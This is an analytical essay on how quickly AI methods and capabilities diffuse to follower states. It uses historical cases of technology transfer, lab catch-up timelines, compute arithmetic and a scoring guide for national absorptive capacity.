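The Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls when it published the study, and claimed in the introduction that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". The intelligence agencies had also recently made the problem one of their missions. CIA director William Casey told the Senate, in the agency's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), that he had set up a new assessment centre and committee to deal with it. The same report admitted that the agencies knew little about how the Soviets used what they acquired.

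The underlying evidence came from a KGB officer, codenamed Farewell, who passed internal documents to the West in 1981. The 1987 panel warned that the people who wrote them might have inflated their successes to please their superiors. The Pentagon acknowledged that Soviet managers also had reason to exaggerate their savings, but it considered the estimates conservative.

These biases probably distort estimates of the total benefit more than estimates of each collector's share, so I would trust the finding that espionage supplied most of the best material more than any figure for years or roubles saved. I would not assume by default that the same holds for AI, however, because the Soviets wanted weapons designs that Western governments had classified, while AI companies sell access to their models and once published most of their methods.

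### How much leaked through open science

A US National Academy of Sciences panel of 19 scientists and academics, led by the physicist Dale Corson, examined whether open research was helping the Soviet military. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), drew on secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The panel concluded that universities and open scientific communication had been the source of "very little" of the problem, and it found no case in which information from American academics had demonstrably helped a Soviet weapon.

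*Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks* (Hilts, 1982) reports that this contradicted what some advisers had been telling Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The panel had an interest too, since its members were scientists judging whether the government should restrict science. They acknowledged that the evidence was poor. An interagency committee had begun studying the problem only in late 1981, and most of what it had collected was anecdotal.

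The panel's conclusion matches the 5% in the Pentagon's table, but the two reports may not be independent confirmations. The panel relied on intelligence officials, who told it that Soviet bloc intelligence services had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology. The officials could have taken that figure from the Farewell papers, which the West already had.

A better reason to be careful about applying the panel's conclusion to AI is that much AI research meets two of the conditions under which the panel said restrictions on university research might be justified. One was that the technology was developing rapidly and took little time to get from basic science to application. The other was that it had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques. A paper on an AI training method may describe something that another laboratory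 can try the same week, whereas in 1982 years of classified engineering usually separated a physics paper from a missile.

The panel was more worried about detailed know-how, which visiting researchers picked up by taking part in American projects. The CIA also reported that an East European intelligence service seldom had to recruit American scientists because they were "so talkative".

### How soon rival companies find out

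Commercial secrets resemble AI methods more closely than weapons blueprints do. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American companies on how fast their technology leaked. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

Those are averages for companies in one country that shared a language, suppliers and a job market, so a foreign rival might take longer. Even after learning how a product works, a rival still has to work out how to make it.

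*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* gives longer times, measured through citations. The most common lag before one American company cited another's was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after somebody has understood an idea, used it and published the result, so these lags include much more than the time the idea stayed secret. Mansfield's figure of a year is a better starting estimate of how long a method stays secret.

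### The Smyth Report and the Soviet bomb

The best-known failure to predict how long a secret would last concerns the atomic bomb. The Soviets learned different things about the bomb from different sources. On 6 August 1945 the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb worked. Six days later the US government released a report by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which described in general terms how the Americans had produced the material for their bombs. The report left out the design of the plutonium bomb, which used explosives to compress a core. The Soviets got that design from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos.

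The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, closely based on the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949. That year the CIA still gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The earliest date was ten months too late, and the most probable almost four years. The analysts could read the Smyth Report, but they did not know about the spying of Klaus Fuchs, who confessed in January 1950.

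The historian David Holloway concluded that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. If so, espionage saved two or three years, and without it the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb would still have been at least six months too late. A CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) went too far in attributing the Soviet nuclear capability to stolen Western secrets.

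Nobody can measure how much of the remaining time the Smyth Report saved. Soviet planners learned from it which approaches had worked, which must have spared them some dead ends, but they also had capable physicists and their own programme. The CIA's forecast range was too narrow because it didn't allow for a channel the analysts couldn't see.

### Three things a rival can know

The same distinctions apply to AI. A rival may know that something works, know the method, or have the engineering detail needed to carry it out well.

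OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, shows how a company can reveal a result while trying to hide the method. Willison's *o1-mini is the most surprising research result I've seen* quotes Jason Wei, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that he could not "spill the secret" but marvelled that a small model had scored above 60% on a mathematics competition. Rivals learned from this that the result was possible and did not require a huge model. OpenAI kept the full reasoning hidden from users, although Fortune (2025) noted that the step-by-step answers might still help train a rival.

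News that a method works can be valuable by itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of such news to that of the first four-minute mile. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it can be done and work on doing it too.

### How soon laboratories matched each other

Ben Cottier studied GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta took 23 months to complete the first successful explicit replication. These figures are old, but they are useful because Cottier also studied what caused the delays.

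OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a paper, so the method was not secret. The cost of computing power held most developers back, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. Cottier put the computing cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million. DeepMind and Google had the money and the people, but it took GPT-3 to convince them that such a model would be so useful.

Secrecy was shorter in later cases, at least after release.

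| What the leader had | What rivals could see | Who matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | a paper on the method | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | a paper and, later, public tools | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model | limited information | an academic team, nearly | 7 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | answers, with the reasoning hidden | DeepSeek's R1-lite-preview | 2 |
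| o1, December 2024 | answers, with the reasoning hidden | DeepSeek-R1 | under 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | an announcement, with access for selected customers | Zhipu, at building cyber exploits | about 5 |

*Reasoning Revealed* reported that DeepSeek's preview model performed about as well as OpenAI's, and *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* described the full R1 as a rival to o1. These comparisons mainly concern reasoning tests, so the match was narrower than they suggest. The Zhipu result is narrower still because it concerns a single skill, and it rests on one developer's finding.

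### Copying or independent discovery?

DeepSeek may have worked out the method, used o1's outputs, or already been working on something similar. The difference matters to a forecast because OpenAI can cut off access to o1's outputs but cannot stop a rival from having the same idea.

OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of copying its models and told American lawmakers that the company was trying to "free-ride" on them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports DeepSeek's rebuttal, and also that the researcher Lewis Tunstall could not be completely sure whether R1's training had used OpenAI examples. But other laboratories' attempts to replicate R1 had convinced him that DeepSeek's recipe, which relied on reinforcement learning, was probably good enough without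 them.

The timing also suggests parallel work. Labenz pointed out in *Emergency Pod* that Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1. Two Chinese companies are unlikely to have finished on the same day unless both had been working on the problem for some time, though both could have started after seeing o1-preview. Distillation may well have helped, but it probably wasn't necessary.

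Z.ai's GLM-5 appeared to match Claude Opus 4.6 faster than any other catch-up in 2026, but almost certainly not by copying it. Fast Company's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Opus 4.6 and that social media users called it a cheap alternative. The magazine said there was no suggestion that Z.ai had borrowed from Anthropic's model. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, and Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a new training run, so Z.ai must have started long before Opus 4.6 came out. Treating that week as the time Anthropic's methods took to spread would be a serious mistake. The social media posts are also weak evidence that the models were equally good.

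The Mythos case is more informative. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos, so Zhipu probably did not copy that model's answers, though it could have learned from other American models. But restricting access to Mythos did not stop Zhipu from reaching one of its most sensitive capabilities within about five months.

Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the research behind it, it would have taken six months for another developer to independently discover either the model's capabilities or the scaling laws it was based on, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgment about something that did not happen. It also covers the first developer anywhere, so a particular follower state would probably take longer. However, many more laboratories now search for the same kinds of improvement than in 2020.

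### What companies can keep to themselves

If a company delays releasing a model or paper, counting from the release date understates how long rivals took to catch up. Cottier estimated that OpenAI delayed publishing GPT-3 by four months and that DeepMind delayed publishing Gopher by nine. Counting from when OpenAI could have published GPT-3, DeepMind took 11 months to produce a better model, rather than seven. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview about two months before any public model matched it. In 2022, Cottier gave a 70% chance that the top three developers would publish less about their language models over time. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 fits that prediction.

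Keeping a method secret after release is harder. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company can lock a model's weights on a few servers, but its methods are also in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A good idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation. The report, written for RAND, identifies 44 ways to obtain such knowledge. Most involve theft, but researchers can also give it away at conferences or over dinner. Strong protection would mean dividing projects so that few people know the whole method and, at the highest levels of security, restricting researchers' travel and communication. Those measures would slow research, so a company would have to give up some of its lead to protect the rest.

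Methods spread quickly between American companies when staff change jobs. They probably spread more slowly this way between the United States and China, since few of the Chinese researchers in the Carnegie study had left American institutions. France is better placed to gain methods through hiring. Epoch AI mentions researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral, though others move from smaller laboratories to richer ones and take their ideas with them.

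Companies seem to protect data and small engineering choices best. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* argues that AI companies don't have much algorithmic "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models are close behind despite having less computing power and worse data. But it notes that even developers of open-weight models usually keep their data mixes secret. A follower may never learn the leader's exact mix, though it may find another that works.

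### How much a secret is worth

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that pace continued, a follower whose methods were *m* months out of date would need 2^(*m*/8) times as much computing power as the leader to reach the same level.

| Age of the follower's methods | Computing power needed, relative to the leader |
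|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times |
| 18 months | 4.8 times |

Keeping a method secret for six months therefore helps a laboratory, but much less than a tenfold advantage in computing power, Epoch AI's rough figure for the gap between rich and poor laboratories. At the same pace, a tenfold advantage equals about 27 months of improvement in methods. The formula is too simple because it treats every improvement as equally useful to everyone. Epoch AI points out that some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so they help the leader more than the follower even when both know them.

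Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reached a similar conclusion from data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They found that greater training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, private techniques and progress that developers shared did much more to reduce the compute needed for a given result. Chinese laboratories have less computing power, so they benefit from techniques that get better results from a smaller training run. Secrecy could therefore matter more to them than the 10% to 20% of frontier differences that compute doesn't explain would suggest.

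### Secrecy assumptions for a forecast

Little evidence supports assuming that a successful AI method will stay secret for years, or that a follower can use it on the day of release. The ranges below are my judgments based on the cases above, and they apply to a follower that already has a good base model and enough computing power for training.

| What the follower needs | How long to assume |
|---|---|
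| To know that something works | 2 to 9 months while the leader keeps it back, then no time at all |
| A working version of a method that changes only post-training | 2 to 6 months after release |
| A working version of a method that requires a new pre-training run | 5 to 9 months after release |
| The leader's engineering detail and data choices | 12 to 24 months, possibly much longer |

The range for post-training methods relies heavily on o1, which may have been unusually easy to match because several laboratories were ready for it. The range for pre-training methods adds three months for the training run. The last range has the weakest support. Its lower end comes from Mansfield and its upper end from Meta's replication of GPT-3, and Meta already had the GPT-3 paper. The 1987 panel noted that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories,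 even with full access to the manufacturing details.

A follower can often find its own solution without the leader's engineering detail, so a forecaster should not assume that the follower must wait for that detail to leak before catching up. The two middle rows matter most for the diffusion rate. In the first section's model, a follower with diffusion rate δ takes on average 1/δ months to learn something. An average delay of five to nine months therefore gives a diffusion rate of 11% to 20% a month, and the 13% in the first section's example corresponds to about seven and a half months.

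Hidden reasoning and tighter defences against distillation could lengthen these delays, and more laboratories working on the same problems could shorten them. The next method that only one company has will be a better test of these delays than another benchmark score. Until then, a forecaster could give about a 10% chance that the follower will still lack an important new method after 18 months. That is higher than the 5% implied by Cottier's range, because his estimate was for the first rival anywhere to obtain a method and companies now publish less.

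## Judging how much a state can absorb

The delays at the end of the last section apply to a follower that already has a good base model and enough computing power. Many states have neither. France had the same legal access to papers and open models as China, but fell much further behind. A likely reason is that France had less absorptive capacity, so a forecaster needs a way to judge that capacity.

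*The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung, 2014) divides absorptive capacity into four abilities: acquiring foreign knowledge, assimilating it (working out what it means), transforming it by combining it with what the state's own people know, and exploiting it in a finished product. Chinese planners use almost the same sequence, which they call "introduce, digest, absorb, and re-innovate". China was already good at the early steps. According to a 2006 assessment, about 400 centres with 50,000 staff analysed foreign technical information, most of it from open sources. China's defence industry struggled most with the last step, because its factories lacked the precision that advanced weapons require. The number of papers a state reads or models it downloads is therefore a poor measure of what it can absorb.

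### Steel plants with machines but no teachers

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build whole industrial complexes in China, an investment worth about 45% of Chinese GDP in 1949. The programme broke down halfway, and *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses that breakdown to separate the effect of machines from the effect of training. It follows 304 steel plants, all meant to duplicate Soviet ones. Each plant was supposed to get Soviet equipment and Soviet experts, who would spend about three years teaching its engineers, supervisors and technicians. But fires and railway accidents destroyed equipment, translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union withdrew its experts over a political quarrel. By then 98 plants had received machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received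 neither and used old Chinese equipment.

How much Chinese steel plants absorbed from the Soviet Union depended heavily on luck. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were supposed to copy the same blast-furnace plant in Volgograd. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. Soviet experts taught the workers at Baotou but had to go home before they reached Tangshan. A visitor in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. At Tangshan, which had the same kind of furnace, workers were copying Soviet products "without thinking" and producing an enormous amount of scrap.

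For six years, the plants that received only machines improved more than those that received nothing. Their advantage then shrank and was gone after 20 years. The plants that had also received training were about 20% ahead of the machines-only plants in output and productivity within 20 years, and about 50% ahead after 40. Their lead grew by only about 1% a year, but it kept growing long after the Soviet machines were obsolete. The trained plants developed new steelmaking processes and replaced the old machines with modern ones, while the machines-only plants upgraded no more than plants that had received nothing.

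Production figures from a command economy can be unreliable, but Giorcelli and Li used internal reports that others in the industry checked. They also point out that after the Sino-Soviet split, the Chinese government had more reason to understate Soviet help than to exaggerate it. The comparison is about as good as any in economic history, because the three groups of plants were similar and on similar trends before the transfers.

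No plant in the study received training without machines, so the study cannot show how well skilled people do when they are short of equipment, which is roughly the position of Chinese AI laboratories. It is more relevant to a state that buys a large data centre before it has people who can use one. Such a state may look successful for several years, as the machines-only plants did.

### Foreign specialists in the Karelian timber industry

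Between 1931 and 1933, Soviet Karelia, a region on the Finnish border, recruited more than 5,000 American and Canadian workers of Finnish descent on two-year contracts, mainly to modernise its timber industry. In *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development*, Markevich and Santavirta (2025) compared wood-processing enterprises in the places where these workers settled with enterprises elsewhere in Karelia and in a neighbouring region that had no such programme.

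Productivity had stagnated in both groups during the 1920s. The specialists' arrival raised output per worker by about 62% relative to the other enterprises. The gain was still present in 1938, when the data end, after the specialists had gone home or Stalin's purges had removed them. They made up at most 8% of the industry's workforce in Karelia, so most of the gain must have come from the methods and machines they introduced and from what they taught local workers.

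The size of the gain depended on the literacy and language of the existing residents. In districts with average literacy (55%), the gain was 39%. Where literacy was 11 percentage points higher, it was 94%. Language mattered because the newcomers spoke Finnish and little or no Russian. In a district with average literacy where nobody spoke Finnish or a related language, the estimated gain was zero. If 40% of the residents spoke one of these languages, the same estimates imply a gain of about 50%.

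The evidence on language is weaker than the evidence on literacy, because language had a clear effect only once Markevich and Santavirta also accounted for literacy. The overall figure is uncertain too. It shrinks by about 40% without adjustments for other Soviet policies, such as forced labour, and rises to between 90% and 100% with a second method, which relies on the secret police's limits on where foreigners could live. Karelian industry as a whole showed no clear gain, and the study cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the equipment that came with it.

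Karelia also started from a very low base. In the late 1920s, Soviet mills dried about 1% of their lumber in kilns, compared with more than 60% in the West. A follower already close to the frontier has few such easy improvements left. The specialists were also cheap to hire because the Great Depression had hit the North American timber industry. Those who came from Canada had been earning about 18% less than other Finnish Canadians in the same industry. A state hiring experienced AI engineers today is bidding against some of the richest companies in the world.

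The two-year contract length in this case is still useful for forecasting. It was long enough for the new methods to stay in use after the people who brought them had left, provided that local workers could understand their teachers.

### Japan's technical books

A follower state can sometimes learn from books alone. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) searched library catalogues in 33 languages and found that in 1870, 84% of all technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Only 71 were in Arabic. Japanese readers were not much better off, and translators struggled because Japanese had no words for many of the new machines.

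The Japanese government dealt with this by producing technical dictionaries and paying for translations on a large scale. Government employees made up 74% of the translators. By 1890 only English and French readers had a larger choice of technical books than Japanese readers. Exports changed at about the same time. In 1883, 25 years after Japan opened to free trade, 80% of its exports were still raw materials and other primary products. Over the next 13 years the share of manufactured goods in exports tripled.

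Japan was also building banks and railways, so the timing alone proves little. Juhász and colleagues compared industries instead. To estimate how much each industry stood to gain from British technology, they measured how closely the wording of its technical manuals resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textiles scored high and charcoal low. Between 1880 and 1910, Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher had annual export growth 12 percentage points higher and annual productivity growth 1.2 points higher.

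Two further comparisons make it likely that the books mattered. The pattern appeared in Japan only after the translations. On average, it didn't appear in regions whose people had few technical books in their own language, though many of these regions also adopted railways and modern banks. Juhász and colleagues conclude that access to written knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation but was not sufficient.

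This seems to conflict with the evidence from the steel plants, where Soviet blueprints lost their value without teachers. The likely explanation is that cotton spinning was an old and thoroughly documented technology. An American manual from 1851 covered everything from the dimensions of the mill to the maintenance of each machine. The Soviet blast furnaces were so new that Soviet experts had to learn to operate them before teaching anyone else.

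AI methods are often only months old, which suggests that much of the know-how is still tacit. But a lot of AI knowledge exists as code, which describes a method more completely than any manual because a computer can run it.

### Why fighter aircraft are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2018) argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that they are now harder to copy, even with globalisation and better communications. For modern weapons, they therefore dispute the belief of many international relations scholars that rising states have an "advantage of backwardness" because they can copy what others have paid to develop.

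In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, an interview with Gady (2019), the Gillis explain that an imitator now needs a much more advanced industrial and scientific base than imitators once did. Much of the know-how is also tacit and spread among a huge number of people, so stealing blueprints or kidnapping one key engineer no longer works. A tiny mistake, such as an impurity in a turbine blade or a coding error in the flight-control software, can be catastrophic. The parts must also be compatible, because even a perfect component may corrode if the metal beside it has the wrong electrical properties.

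The Gillis tested the argument on Imperial Germany's imitation of the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* and China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. They summarise both cases in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). They chose China because its foreign investment, trade and cyber espionage should have made copying easy. Yet its most advanced jet engines were still exploding in ground tests in 2019, although it had been working on the relevant type since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade.

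Two cases are limited evidence, and these two differ in more than the complexity of the weapon. Germany before the First World War was already a leading industrial power with excellent steel and engineering companies. It may have succeeded because it had a lot of absorptive capacity, not because battleships were easy to copy.

Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal. The political scientist Robert Farley raised two objections in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), published in The Diplomat. He argued that governments restrict exports of military technology because technical barriers alone are not high enough to prevent copying, and that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which states acquire advanced weapons legitimately. His first objection is a good one, but it applies most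 strongly to finished products. A government may restrict sales of an engine because a buyer could use it at once, even if the buyer could never manufacture it.

China's record since 2019 gives the Gillis' critics some support. McCabe (2026), in *The Emergence of an Air and Space Superpower*, writes that China has deployed much more capable weapons, improving its position against the United States as well as its neighbours. Ecklebe, an analyst quoted in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), considers China's air defences formidable because radars, passive detectors and satellites all send data to shared command centres. The individual devices for finding stealth aircraft are unproven or have serious limitations. The Gillis considered integration "fundamentally important" for any country trying to catch up, and China seems to have learned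 some of it, at least for a system it designed itself.

### From fighters to software

In a later note for the NATO Defense College, Gilli and Gilli wrote that ships and aircraft that have to operate against serious opposition are especially hard to copy. Only some parts of AI share the features that make a fighter hard to copy.

| What makes a fighter hard to copy | Running a copied model | Training a rival model | Making advanced AI chips |
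|---|---|---|---|
| Needs an advanced industrial base | no, if computing power is available | indirectly, through chips | yes |
| Small errors can ruin the product | no, the copy is exact | sometimes, but tests find many of them | yes |
| Know-how is tacit and widely spread | very little | partly | yes |
| Parts must work together | already done | yes | yes |

The argument doesn't apply to a downloaded model, which is identical to the original, but chip-making illustrates it as well as fighter aircraft do. Training a new model falls between downloading one and making chips. The developer has to make data, software and tens of thousands of chips work together, and a large run can fail in ways that only experienced engineers recognise.

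But experience is easier to get in AI than in aviation. In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), the Gillis argued that China would need long and expensive trial and error before it could build the best weapons. An AI laboratory can test an idea on a small model in days, and a failed run costs money but doesn't destroy an aircraft. DeepSeek's staff trained mostly in China, which shows how much people can learn from practice at home.

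China's own record is the best test of the Gillis' argument. After more than 30 years of work, its most advanced jet engines still failed on the ground, whereas its AI developers took 14 months from GPT-4's release to pass it. They learned far faster even though China had access to much the same espionage and foreign training for both technologies. A forecaster should therefore apply the argument to the supply of chips and give it little weight for models, though it may become more relevant to models if training runs keep getting larger and harder to manage.

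### Researchers, engineering practice, data and capital

China has plenty of AI researchers. In MacroPolo's conference data, 47% of the top researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Many of them worked abroad, but enough stayed to staff several strong laboratories.

Engineering practice is harder to observe because much of it is tacit. The best outside evidence is a competitive model that a state's developers pre-trained themselves. Fine-tuning a foreign model shows much less. China is unusually strong by this standard. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all released models between April and July 2026 that were less than nine months behind the frontier at the time, as measured by Epoch AI's index.

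Having several capable laboratories makes a follower less dependent on one company's decisions. The laboratories can try different methods, and engineers who move between them spread what works. But chips split among eight laboratories cannot all go into one training run, and Soviet organisations that competed for the same IBM computer had a similar problem. In China, the benefits so far seem to have outweighed this drawback, and the company with the best model has changed repeatedly. If the largest training runs become decisive, Beijing might have to choose which laboratories get the chips.

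Public text is available almost everywhere, so a lack of data seldom stops a follower from building a base model. Data for post-training is scarce, such as difficult tasks with reliable answers and records of agents doing long jobs. Distillation supplies much of this data cheaply, which is one reason better defences against it could hurt followers. A follower can replace some of the data by paying experts to write tasks or by learning from its own users. China's large domestic market gives it an advantage over most states in learning from users.

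Capital pays for the other parts of absorption, including the mistakes made while learning. Samsung survived its early losses in memory chips because the rest of the group could cover them. A state whose only AI company needs a profit next year can afford fewer such losses. But even with enough money, gaining practice takes time, as shown by the steel plants that bought only machines.

### How much computing power decides

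Developers use computing power to run experiments, train the final model and serve customers. A shortage affects each use differently, so a single national total for computing power can be misleading.

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both treat computing power as the main constraint on China. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and the shortage keeps its leading lab about six months behind. In its *2028* essay, Anthropic makes a similar case for chip controls and argues that Chinese companies have stayed close partly by distilling American models and getting around the controls.

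China's shortage of computing capacity is large. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Some arithmetic shows how long the lag would be if that ratio decided everything. A developer with 7% of the leader's computing power and equally good methods needs a 14-fold improvement to match the leader's present model. In the last section's figures, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the follower relies on that alone, it needs 31 months, because

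8 × log₂(1 / 0.07) ≈ 31

If its computing power also quadruples every year, the follower gains another two doublings a year and needs about 13 months. China's actual lag is six to eight months, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a three- to fivefold disadvantage rather than a 14-fold one.

The difference probably has two causes. One is that Chinese developers can use more chips than Horinger holds. They have other sites and rent chips in South-East Asia, while no American laboratory devotes the whole of the world's largest data centre to one training run. The other is that followers get more out of each chip. They can skip experiments that the leader has already shown to be useless, and distillation saves them some of the work of post-training.

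Computing power still matters despite efficiency gains. Mertens and colleagues find that it matters most at the frontier, and Epoch AI points out that some methods save more in larger runs. These findings suggest that a follower can stay close with far less computing power than the leader but will find it much harder to get ahead.

A shortage of computing power matters most for experiments. Epoch AI has estimated that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. While a follower is behind, it can use the leader's successes to choose which experiments to run. Once it draws level, it loses this guidance and has to use its own computing power on experiments that fail. In the first section's terms, a shortage of computing power reduces the follower's own research rate more than its diffusion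 rate.

Serving customers is a weaker constraint on learning, because a company can release open weights and let others pay to run its models, though it gives up revenue and some information about how customers use them. The constraint has grown stronger with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate huge numbers of attempts during training. Chips serving customers are unavailable for that work.

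The view that computing power determines the size of the lag therefore does not adequately explain why China trails by six to eight months instead of two years. It better explains why the lag has not disappeared. A forecaster could test this view by tracking the lag after a large change in the supply of chips. If Chinese companies could no longer rent computing power abroad and the lag stayed the same for 18 months, computing power would look less important than it does now.

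### Do AI assistants make absorption easier?

An engineer in a follower state can ask an AI model to explain a paper, rewrite its code for a different chip or work out why a training run has failed. This makes written knowledge easier to use, much as the Japanese dictionaries did. Anthropic's allegation that Alibaba used Claude to help build its training infrastructure suggests that laboratories already find such help useful.

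AI assistants help least with knowledge that nobody has written down. They may also discourage people from acquiring it, because an engineer who accepts a suggested fix without understanding it is in much the same position as the workers at Tangshan. Cohen and Levinthal's argument applies here too, since somebody who knows little about training models will struggle to tell a good answer from one that only sounds plausible. Assistants probably help most in states that already have competent engineers but too few of them.

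The leader also has assistants, and its laboratories get the best ones first. In the first section's example, the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower is 12 points and six months behind. If assistants speed up research by a quarter in both states, the leader's monthly gain rises from 2 points to 2.5, while the follower's own research adds 0.5 points a month instead of 0.4.

| Effect of assistants on learning from the leader | Gap settles at | Lag settles at |
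|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | 6 months |
| Diffusion rate also rises by a quarter | 12 points | 4.8 months |

Assistants shorten the lag in this example only if they help the follower learn from the leader, as well as speeding up the follower's own research. Nobody has measured whether they help with that learning. For a follower with good engineers, a forecaster could reasonably raise the diffusion rate by anything from zero to a quarter, as long as the forecaster also raises the leader's rate of progress.

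If AI agents come to do most AI research, a laboratory's effective number of researchers would depend on how many agents it can run. A state short of chips would then also be short of researchers, and China's large supply of human talent would be less valuable. This is the strongest version of the AI Futures Project's view. Forecasts that extend beyond a year or two should include a scenario in which agents do most AI research.

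### France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

Unlike China, France can legally buy the best American chips and pay openly for most American models. It has good researchers and a company, Mistral, that has repeatedly trained its own models. But it depends on that one company, and this access has not made up for having fewer laboratories and less money to spend on training.

South Korea has a broader industrial base, including two of the three main makers of the memory that AI chips need. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build Korean models, and that October Nvidia announced it would supply the country with more than 260,000 chips. South Korea has caught up quickly before, in memory chips, but engineers who are excellent at making memory do not necessarily know how to train models.

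The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and energy. In 2023 a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. The country has since agreed to host a data-centre campus of up to five gigawatts, which American companies are to operate. A forecaster should not count all of that as Emirati computing power. If American companies run the machines and sell most of the capacity, local developers may learn little from the project. The capacity they can use also won't help for long without trained people.

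The UAE also relies heavily on foreign researchers. Karelia suggests that this can work if the foreigners teach people who stay. For a forecaster, the number of local engineers each foreign team trains is therefore more informative than the number of foreigners the state hires.

### A scoring guide

A forecaster can score any state from 0 to 3 on each of five components. The thresholds are judgment calls, chosen so that an outsider can apply them using public evidence.

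| Component | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | very few | enough for one strong team | enough for several teams | a pool similar to the leader's |
| Engineering practice | only uses or adapts foreign models | trains its own, over 18 months behind | one developer less than 18 months behind | three or more developers less than 12 months behind |
| Data for post-training | none of its own | some paid experts or local users | large supplies of both | similar to the leader's |
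| Computing power for research and training, relative to the leader | under 1% | 1–5% | 5–25% | over 25% |
| Capital | cannot pay for a frontier-style run | can pay for one | can pay for one every year | can pay for several developers |

Computing power means the capacity that the state's own developers can use, wherever it is located, and excludes capacity that foreign companies control. It also excludes capacity for serving models to users, because a follower can let others run its models.

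The forecaster then averages the scores for researchers and engineering practice into a score for *skills*, and the other three into a score for *means*. The state's overall score is the lower of the two. An ordinary average would let a large data centre make up for a lack of engineers, and the steel plants are good evidence that it can't. There is less support for assuming that a lack of means is equally limiting, since no plant received training without machines, and China has done better than its supply of chips would suggest.

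| State | Researchers | Engineering | Data | Computing power | Capital | Skills | Means | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1–2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5–2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5–1.7 |
| France | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

These scores are rough, and those for South Korea and the UAE are the least certain. The difference between South Korea and France is too small to mean anything. The table does show where extra effort would help. More chips would raise the scores of China and France, but not that of the UAE, which needs people who have trained large models.

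The score should affect the diffusion rate in the calculation, but it cannot supply a rate by itself. China has a higher score and a shorter lag than France, which fits the guide, but one comparison is weak evidence, especially because the engineering score already depends on how far behind a state's models are. A forecaster who has measured a follower's diffusion rate directly should use that measurement instead of the score, to avoid counting the same evidence twice, and keep the score for states with too few models to measure.

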